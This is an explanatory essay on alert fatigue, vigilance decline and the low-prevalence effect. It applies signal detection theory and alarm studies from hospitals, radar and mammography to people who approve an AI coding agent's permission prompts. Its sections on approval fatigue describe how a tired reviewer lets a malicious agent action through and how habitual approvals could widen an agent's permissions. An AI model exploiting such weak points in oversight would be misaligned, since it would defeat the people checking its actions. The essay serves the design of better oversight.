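# Alert Fatigue and Interruption Budgets in Human Oversight of Automated Systems

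## What human oversight asks of a person

An alert, or alarm, is a signal from a machine that something may need a person's attention, such as a heart monitor's tone or a cockpit warning light. Alert fatigue occurs when a person responds less to alerts or requests after receiving many of them, most of little value. An interruption budget, also called an attention budget, is a limit on how many requests a person receives in a period, or on how much time the person spends reviewing them.

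Both terms come from the study of human oversight. In human oversight, a machine does the work and a person stays close enough to catch its mistakes. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants have depended on this for decades, and people who use AI agents now do too. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, such as running commands or editing files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene where its risks require it. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly says that effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Under either standard, a click isn't effective oversight if the person would have made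 it whatever the screen showed.

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that more checking does not necessarily mean more safety. The paper compares two imaginary guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions must wait for a person. Guard A sends its reviewer five actions a day and Guard B sends five hundred. Turan expects most people to call Guard B safer. But Guard A's reviewer reads each request, while Guard B's reviewer is tired and primed to keep clicking by the three-hundredth routine approval, and so approves a malicious action deep in the queue along with everything before it.

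Guard B could still be the better choice, since careful reading doesn't help if Guard A picks the wrong five actions. But the example undermines the assumption that each extra request is an independent check that can only help, because all the requests draw on the same person's attention. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both build agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

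### Watching, answering and approving

"Oversight" is a loose word for at least three jobs, and they fail in different ways.

A person who watches a system continuously, such as an operator monitoring a wall of dials or an engineer following an agent's log, has to notice problems unprompted, and the process continues until they do. Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because vigilance is hard to sustain. The job can also erode the competence it relies on, because physical skills deteriorate without use, as Bainbridge (1983) observed of industrial operators.

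Answering alerts is a different job because a machine monitors the process and alerts the person. This saves a great deal of attention, but it also puts two detectors in series, the machine and then the person, so the person may never look at what the machine fails to flag. Often the process keeps running during an alert, so the person can ignore it without immediate consequence.

An approval request, or permission prompt, pauses a system before it acts until a person allows or refuses the action. If the person doesn't respond, the system doesn't act, which is an advantage when the action is irreversible. But the pause usually delays something the reviewer wants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal with the system while also judging the accuracy, safety and possible consequences of its steps. A programmer who clicks "allow" gets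 the program sooner, whereas few safety inspectors have that kind of stake in their decisions.

These jobs overlap, and a design change often replaces one with another. If a company replaces permission prompts with an automatic filter, its engineers no longer approve actions, but somebody still has to answer the filter's alerts or watch for what it lets through. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a general shift from commanding computers to supervising them. One supervisor can follow a single agent closely but cannot follow hundreds, so somebody has to set rules for when an agent should escalate a decision to a person. Whoever sets those rules has to weigh the delay and lost attention of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

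### An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day

The trade-offs are easier to see in an example in which an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one person is available to answer requests. Five of the actions are harmful, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a password to an outside address.

These figures are illustrative, and real agents differ widely in how much they do and how often their actions go wrong. But a heavy load of requests is realistic enough. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Approving all 1,000 actions in the example, at half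 a minute each, would take a person eight hours and twenty minutes.

Deciding whether an action is harmful is a detection task, and signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of describing such tasks. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. An action is either harmful or not, and the person either judges it harmful or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

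| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (5 a day) | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action (995 a day) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The last name is confusing at first because the reviewer has just allowed something. The reviewer correctly rejects the idea that there is a problem.

A machine that selects actions for review produces the same four outcomes one step earlier, including flagging a harmless action and failing to flag a harmful one. Reserving "false alarm" for the machine's needless request and calling the person's needless "no" a "wrong refusal" keeps the two steps distinct. "Miss" can cover both steps, because the harmful action goes ahead either way.

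### Telling cases apart and being ready to say "problem"

Two equally perceptive reviewers can produce different mixtures of these outcomes. The psychologist David Heeger illustrates this in *Signal Detection Theory* with two equally well-trained radiologists who examine the same scan for tumours. One regards a missed tumour as far worse than an unnecessary biopsy and says "tumour" on slight evidence. The other worries about needless surgery and requires stronger evidence.

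Each action an agent takes arouses some degree of suspicion in its reviewer. Harmful actions tend to arouse more than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a legitimate clean-up command can look alarming and the theft of a password can look routine. The reviewer refuses any action that arouses suspicion above a certain level, called the response criterion. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two ranges divided by their spread. Raising the criterion leads to more misses, where the reviewer approves a harmful action, and lowering it leads to more wrong refusals. To reduce both at once, the reviewer needs a higher d′, which might come from better information about each action or from closer reading.

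Two proportions are enough to estimate both quantities. H is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the cases below it, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means that the reviewer demands more evidence before refusing.

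Suppose the reviewer in the example sees all 1,000 actions, stops 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the rest. The reviewer's d′ is about 2.1, and each day they stop four harmful actions and hold up about a hundred harmless ones. Colleagues complain about the delays, so the reviewer becomes more lenient, until wrong refusals fall to 1%, or about ten a day. The reviewer's d′ has not changed, but the catch rate has dropped to about 42%. For a reviewer who has stopped reading and refuses one request in ten at random, H and F are both 10% and d′ is zero. This reviewer wrongly refuses about a hundred actions a day and stops, on average, one harmful action every two days.

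A plain accuracy score is nearly useless for separating these people, because somebody who allowed everything would be right 99.5% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models in the overseer's role, adds that a judge's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling the difference or because it has become more suspicious, and that these two causes have opposite implications for design. The approval rate has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 actions would approve 99.5%, so the figure alone can't show whether anyone is reading.

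Where the criterion ought to sit depends on how rare harm is and on what each kind of error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual rule. In terms of the example, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where:

β = (harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (value of a correct approval + cost of a wrong refusal) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

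The first factor is 995 ÷ 5, or 199. If the two sums in brackets are equal, meaning that as much is at stake in a harmless action as in a harmful one, the evidence has to favour harm by 199 to 1 to justify a refusal. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 then does best by refusing almost nothing, and catches fewer than one harmful action in ten. If about 200 times as much is at stake in the harmful action, the two factors cancel. The same reviewer should then stop a little over four of the five harmful actions a day, but also wrongly refuse about 140 harmless ones.

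A person who approves nearly every request may have stopped paying attention, or may be responding sensibly to a stream in which harm is rare and every refusal is a nuisance. Urging the second kind of person to concentrate would probably achieve little. They would need a reason to give more weight to missing a harmful request, or requests that make harmful actions easier to tell from harmless ones.

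### Too many requests and too few failures

Alert fatigue comes from too many requests. Its counterpart, complacency, is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Complacency can develop even in someone who receives hardly any alerts, because it comes from a long period in which the system worked and checking found nothing wrong.

One difference between alert fatigue and complacency lies in the criterion a person uses to decide whether there is a problem. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that a person using an alert system should have two criteria, so that they are readier to see a problem when the system has raised an alert and less ready when it has not. A fatigued person's readiness hardly changes when an alert arrives. A complacent person takes a reasonable habit too far and treats the system's silence, or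 its usual good record, as conclusive.

Guard B becomes the worse guard if fatigue lowers the reviewer's catch rate enough. In the example, the average number of harmful actions stopped each day is five times the share of them that reaches the reviewer times the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a reviewer who sees all 1,000 actions catches only 30% of the harmful ones, which stops 1.5 a day. Suppose also that a filter forwards 50 actions, including four of the five harmful ones, and that a fresher reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions forwarded. That stops 3.2 a day. But if the filter forwards only one of the five, the reviewer stops 0.8 a day, and asking about everything is better. These catch rates are invented, like the rest of the example. The case for asking less depends on how good the filter is and how steeply attention falls with load, and both have to be measured.

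The obvious remedies for fatigue and complacency conflict. Designers can reduce fatigue by filtering requests or letting the agent proceed alone in routine cases. But if the filter works, the person sees fewer failures and has less reason to keep checking what never reaches them, which can lead to complacency. Designers might counter complacency by requiring more confirmations or adding warnings that the system can be wrong, but these are further requests, most of which will turn up nothing, and so they add to fatigue.

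*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the EU law's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It warns that measures against the bias can also lead people to discount the system's output too heavily. In detection terms, their criterion has dropped too far and they reject good work. Whether this does more harm than good depends on the costs in the formula for β, and the paper allows that overcorrection may suit the purpose of oversight better than overreliance.

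It would help designers to know which fault is present, but the record often doesn't show it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permission requests, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A log of fifty approvals in a row looks the same in each case. If a tool treated those approvals as a sign of trust and widened the agent's permissions, a tired user would see fewer prompts, but the agent would gain freedom the user may never have meant to grant.

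## Why most alerts turn out to be false

A filter that selects actions for human review can catch most harmful actions and still send the reviewer mostly harmless ones. Suppose a rule flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Of the example agent's 1,000 actions a day, it flags an average of 4.5 of the five harmful ones and 99.5 of the 995 harmless ones. On average, only 4.3% of the reviewer's 104 daily alerts are real.

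That 4.3% is the rule's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the detection rate (the share of harmful actions that the rule flags), the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that it flags) and the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful, here 0.5%):

positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

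With the example's numbers, that is 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.0995), or 0.043.

The detection rate, which is the share of threats that trigger an alarm, is easy to confuse with the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an airport security officer whose alarm responds correctly to 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the alarms are real. The term "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous because some writers use it for the share of alerts that are false. In the agent example that share is 95.7%, while the false-alarm rate in the formula is 10%.

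The predictive value changes a great deal with the base rate and the false-alarm rate:

| | Alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 104 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| Harmful actions ten times rarer | 100 | 0.45 | 0.4% |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower | 14 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Both changes | 10 | 0.45 | 4.3% |

If the agent becomes ten times safer, the reviewer gets almost as many alerts as before, but a real one appears only about every two days. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold removes about 90 alerts a day without losing any real ones. Better detection hardly improves the predictive value, which would rise only to 4.8% even if the rule caught all five harmful actions.

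The rule is informative even though only 4.3% of its alerts are correct. A flagged action is almost nine times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only about one unflagged action in 1,800 is harmful. A reviewer who read all 104 alerts with full attention would see 90% of the harmful actions while reading only about a tenth of all actions. But reviewers might not sustain that attention when about 22 alerts in 23 are false.

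### Rare events and the warning threshold

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, apply this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They accept that radars had become cheap and reliable, sensors less noisy, and algorithms accurate for some kinds of crash. But perfect detection is hard to achieve, and collisions are so rare that a sensitive system with few errors can still give mostly false warnings. For example, if a device warns of 99% of dangerous approaches and 1% of safe ones, and one approach in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one warning in a hundred is real. Drivers dislike false warnings, so a device that does very well in tests may still be a poor alarm.

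Raising a system's warning threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it issues an alert, often leaves the predictive value low. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that this is true even of very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare. The threshold is the machine's equivalent of the reviewer's response criterion, and raising it involves the same trade-off.

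The rule in the example has a d′ of about 2.6. If the scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, raising the threshold until the rule flags only 1% of harmless actions reduces its detection rate from 90% to 59%. The reviewer then gets 13 alerts a day, of which three are real. If the rule flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, 60% of its alerts are real, but it misses 3.5 of the five harmful actions. The table's third row keeps all 4.5 real alerts, which would take a better detector, with a d′ of about 3.6, and not just a stricter threshold.

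### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Designers usually set alert thresholds low. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), for example, describes how manufacturers of patient monitors deliberately choose settings with low specificity, so many harmless cases trigger an alarm.

When each alarm is considered alone, even weak evidence can justify an alert if a miss does hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, whereas a needless alarm takes perhaps half a minute of a nurse's time. Designers probably also favor more alarms because they fear blame. After a death, investigators can ask why the monitor didn't sound an alarm and who chose its settings, but nobody investigates the time a nurse loses to a false alarm, and the manufacturer doesn't pay for it.

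This reasoning assumes that the person will handle each alert equally well however many there are. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm might outperform a person without one only if the false-alarm rate was relatively low. A threshold that minimises the machine's misses may therefore increase the number of problems that the machine and the person together miss.

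*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), which proposes a new kind of alert for intensive care, would have the clinical team agree on a tolerable number of alerts before anyone trains the model. In the paper's example, a 20-bed unit has 120 occasions a day on which the model could raise an alert. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day and want at least one in three to need action, the model can alert on no more than 1.7% of those occasions. This limits the demands on staff time but not the number of missed patients, which depends on how good the model is. The team would therefore also need to know how many patients the model misses at that setting.

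Rules that are each reasonable can also produce too many false alarms together. Suppose a company gives its agent 20 independent rules, each of which flags 1% of harmless actions. Each rule raises about ten false alarms a day, which its author could easily defend. Together, the rules flag 18% of harmless actions, or about 181 a day.

Broad rules can produce most of a system's alerts, as they did for drug allergies at a large Alabama hospital. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts there in 2023. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest appeared because the prescribed drug belonged to the same class or a related group. Warning about a close chemical relative of a drug that once caused a reaction is reasonable, but in 52% of all the alerts,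 the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the allergy was recorded. The researchers treat this as a sign that the patient could probably tolerate the drug, though they caution that clinicians may also have been dismissing alerts out of habit.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

The most detailed count of hospital alarms comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The study included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds.

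The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital had restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important. The other 381,560 were audible, which works out to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists examined all 12,671 alarms of six types that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, which gives a predictive value of about 11%. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for a type of slow heartbeat. The scientists could see seven leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, while the bedside screen showed only two. They could also check blood pressure and oxygen signals where available. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

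One unusual patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses examined, so the average depends heavily on that patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. A more important limit is that the nurses examined only rhythms that had set off an alarm, so the study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed, or how many more they would have missed with a stricter threshold.

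Rarity was only part of the problem. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one of the seven leads. The monitors missed it, often because the signal was weak in the leads they relied on. Drew and colleagues attribute part of this to a US standard that requires monitors to ignore very small electrical waves, so that residual activity in a stopped heart isn't counted as a beat. Manufacturers often set the cut-off higher than the standard requires, so their monitors miss real but weak heartbeats and raise the alarm. An algorithm that used all seven leads could probably have avoided many of these false alarms without a stricter cut-off.

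Newer counts are still high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months of 2023. The two busier departments averaged one every 30 seconds. About 85% were technical alarms, which concern the equipment rather than the patient. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. These totals aren't directly comparable with the San Francisco figures because the wards, patients and types of alarm differ. A short alarm also isn't necessarily false, since a baby's oxygen level can drop and recover by itself.

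### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be correct and still require no action. In driving research, Lees and Lee make a similar distinction between false and unnecessary warnings in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*. A false warning sounds at random, and the driver can't connect it to anything on the road. An unnecessary warning sounds when the system detects a situation that its algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not.

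Hospitals call an alarm non-actionable when it requires no response from staff. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that staff already knew about. In a six-day stay, the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for it, and another 15,433 for a fast heart rate because the patient's usual rate was slightly above the default limit. The monitor detected the rhythm correctly, so someone needed to change the settings, and a better detector would not have helped.

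Some alarms remain in use after medical practice has changed. The most common alarm in the San Francisco study, with 854,901 instances, was for premature beats. Monitors began to flag these beats when doctors treated them with drugs, but a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors no longer consider the beats a reason to act, and the hospital had silenced the alarms, but they still appeared as text.

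Other non-actionable alarms are harder to remove. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Drew and colleagues consider a 30-second alarm delay too long, because all 12 were life-threatening emergencies and five of the six patients involved died. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for this rhythm. The brief episodes and the deadly ones may look the same when an alarm starts, and the alarms for the 156 episodes that ended by themselves were partly a consequence of warning early about the other 12.

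The share of alarms that count as actionable also depends on how a study defines an action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. Its own method counts an alarm as actionable if a treatment, such as a change in medication or breathing support, was recorded soon afterwards. This is workable for a database of 13.5 million alarms, but it will label some useful alarms as non-actionable, such as one that leads a nurse to examine the patient and correctly decide to wait. A company would have the same problem if it counted every approved request from an AI agent as needless, because some of those requests would have been worth reviewing.

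### Alerts that state a likelihood

An ordinary alert gives the same signal for strong and weak evidence. A likelihood alert has two or more grades, such as red for a probable problem and amber for a possible one. In the agent example, a designer could keep the original threshold for amber and, for red, use the threshold that flags 1% of harmless actions. The reviewer would still receive 104 alerts a day. Of these, 13 would be red, with three of them real, and 91 would be amber, with 1.5 real. The reviewer could then check the red alerts first, although the detector would be no more accurate.

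Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested graded alerts on 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. One version of the system showed only red alerts. The other raised the same number of alerts but made most of them amber. When participants could not check an alert, those with the red-only system acted on about two-thirds of its alerts. Those with the graded system acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and they made fewer wrong decisions. When participants could check each container, both groups made equally few mistakes, but the graded group still did better at ordering chemicals because they checked fewer of the red alerts.

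Checking was quick in that experiment and always gave the answer. In a follow-up by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, graded alerts lost their advantage when checking took more effort. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested an aid for baggage screeners. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people told harmful bags from harmless ones less well with graded alerts than with plain ones, and less well than the aid did alone. There was no significant difference at 70% or 80%. Each of these groups had only six people, so the result is weak evidence.

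The choice of accuracy figures also matters. Du and colleagues gave 60 people an imperfect threat detector and different figures about its accuracy. Participants relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, when they knew its predictive values or its overall chance of being right than when they knew its detection rate and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat. Using those last two figures requires combining them with the base rate, which people find hard.

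Useful alert grades are harder to design when problems are rare. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, 14 of every 16 red alerts were real, so participants had good reason to act on them at once. In the agent example, only about one red alert in four is real. For red alerts to be right as often as in the experiment, the threshold would have to be so strict that only about one harmful action in nine turned red. The rest would be amber, mixed in with about a hundred harmless actions a day, or would raise no alert.

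## How attention declines during long watches and when problems are rare

Fewer false alarms would help reviewers, but their attention also fails for other reasons. People who watch for a problem tend to miss more as the watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). They also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even at the start of a shift (the low-prevalence effect).

### Mackworth's clock test

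In the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they noticed fewer of the signals as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, and submarines passed undetected. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known experiments in 1948.

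In the task Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

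Detections fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The participants who took a break recovered completely. Mackworth had others wait for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, count the call as an interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another version, Mackworth told participants to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this also made no difference.

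### What makes the decline steeper

The pace of events is probably the task feature that most affects how attention declines. An event is anything the person has to check, and most are harmless. Attention declines more steeply when events come quickly, even if the share that matters stays the same. Faint signals also steepen the decline. Irregular timing lowers detection because people can't rest between events.

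Memory demands also affect the decline. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Parasuraman had people listen for rare signals in a stream of sounds. In one version, each sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone within it. In the other, each sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Detections fell in both versions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when listeners both relied on memory and heard 30 sounds a minute instead of 15.

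An engineer watching an agent's log scroll past quickly faces these difficulties together. The engineer often can't tell from a command alone whether it is legitimate, so they have to compare it with what they remember of the user's request.

The decline is well known, but its size is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, with almost all of the decline occurring in the first 35 minutes or so. Detection of moving signals declined more, perhaps because of eye fatigue. But none of the studies met Teichner's original standards. Most gave participants very little practice, and few established how well people could detect the signals before the watch began.

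### Depletion, boredom or caution

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review competing explanations for why attention declines. According to resource-depletion theory, keeping watch is demanding and uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. This fits evidence that the decline is often steeper on harder tasks and after lost sleep. According to underload theories, attention declines because monotony lets the mind wander. Supporting this view, people report more stray thoughts as a task goes on and perform better when it is more varied or engaging. One study found a marked decline when demands were low or high but not when they were moderate. That result would be consistent with both explanations, but later work has not always replicated it.

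Other theories hold that the supply of attention stays constant and people gradually direct it elsewhere. On the opportunity-cost account, they weigh the benefit of continuing against what else they could be doing or thinking about, mostly without being aware of it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. A simple depletion theory has trouble explaining this, because interest doesn't refill a supply. But the result doesn't rule out depletion, since people might keep a reserve that they use only when the task seems worth it.

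Researchers also disagree about what declines. A person who misses more signals may have lower sensitivity (d′), a higher response criterion, or moments of not looking (lapses). Many early studies found a change only in the criterion, but See and colleagues (1995) analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

Some of that loss may be an artefact of how sensitivity is calculated. Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people rarely raise false alarms in many vigilance tasks. If people become more cautious about reporting a target, their hits drop but their false alarms can hardly fall any further, so their calculated sensitivity drops too. In their experiment, people picked out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream included other animals as lures, which made false alarms more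 likely. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, people had become more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

Lapses can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the reviewer in the agent example, who stops 80% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, starts approving 30% of actions without reading them. The catch rate falls to 56% and wrong refusals fall to 7%. The formulas now give a lower d′ (1.6, down from 2.1) and a higher criterion, although the reviewer judges the actions they do read exactly as before.

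Researchers separate these causes by varying how obvious the signals are. People who aren't looking miss even obvious signals, whereas people who have become cautious about reporting signals mostly miss faint ones. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, attributes the decline to caution and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* adds a change in how often people guess, and also finds no loss of sensitivity. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* also finds more lapses over time, but they had a modest effect on responses, which other changes partly offset.

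Klein and Feltmate still think people may lose sensitivity in some tasks. But if lapses and caution cause most of the decline in detection, a reviewer late in a session could often still recognise a harmful action, and the difficulty would be getting them to look and to act on what they see.

### Experts who read mammograms

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of real monitoring work. A wartime radar study and a Norwegian study of breast screening found some decline. A later study of 16 radar operators found none. In the fourth, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, though there was some decline when the workload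 was high.

Their own study used the records of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts still found cancer at the same rate after 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which for most of them meant more than two hours of work. Meanwhile, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases later in the session don't explain these changes, because in one arm of the trial two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the pattern.

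Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts required stronger evidence to recall a woman as they worked. The experts had started out recalling women on such slight evidence that the change mostly reduced false alarms. In Norway, a similar shift may have led readers to miss some cancers. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%.

A mammogram also stays on the screen until the expert moves on, and the expert decides when to rest. Mackworth's participants had neither advantage.

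### When the target is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they call something a target and to give up the search sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare.

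*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in criterion, so the true average may be lower.

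Expertise made no reliable difference in that analysis. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, though rarity probably doesn't explain all of those misses.

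A stricter criterion is reasonable under the formula for β when targets are rare, but it is a mistake when missing a target, such as a bomb or a tumour, does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Five harmful actions in 1,000

The reviewer in the agent example, who spends half a minute on each action, would see a harmful one about every 100 minutes, while Mackworth's participants saw a signal about every 100 seconds. The reviewer would see no harmful actions in roughly three out of four half-hour periods.

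Suppose this reviewer misses 7% of harmful actions in a test where half of the actions are harmful. If the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment carried over, the reviewer would miss 30% in ordinary work, or 1.5 of the five harmful actions each day. If the reviewer also approved 30% of actions without reading them, they would then catch 49% of the harmful ones, and about 2.5 harmful actions a day would go ahead.

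The effect of rarity could be larger than this because harm is half as common here as in Wolfe's rarest condition. Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed tested rates below 1%. The effect could also be smaller, because a reviewer of agent actions seldom learns whether each decision was right. In experiments on road hazards and blood cells, rarity made people stricter only when the researchers gave them feedback.

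When it comes to the effects of time on task, approval requests are more like mammograms than Mackworth's clock, because a request stays on the screen and the reviewer sets the pace. Review times and the rarity of problems are also similar, since the mammography experts took a median of 36 seconds per case and screening found cancer in 0.8% of the women. But those experts read at least 5,000 cases a year, had professional reasons to look for cancer, and shared each case with a second reader. A programmer approving their own agent's actions usually has none of these advantages, so the mammography results can't show how far a catch rate falls over a coding session.

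### What breaks, practice and feedback can restore

Breaks often help during long watches. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detections and the slowing of responses. But not every study has found a benefit, and in breast screening a break seems mainly to have reset the experts' criterion for recalling women. After 20 minutes or more away, they recalled more women again but did not find more cancers. Such a reset might help a reviewer who had become too lenient, but it would also lead to more wrong refusals.

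*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that people who oversee agents rotate between tasks and learn to notice when their attention is flagging. Rotation fits the evidence on breaks. Self-monitoring seems less promising, because Mackworth's warning to be on high alert achieved little. Neither measure changes how rare harmful actions are, so even a rested reviewer would still see only five in 1,000.

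Practice can teach people what to look for, and Teichner cites two studies in which it considerably reduced misses. But Teichner, who had been a subject in such experiments, suspected that people put less effort into each successive session. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made some detection tasks automatic, and performance on those tasks held steady throughout the watch. This probably works best when the signals always look alike, but harmful agent actions often look different from one another.

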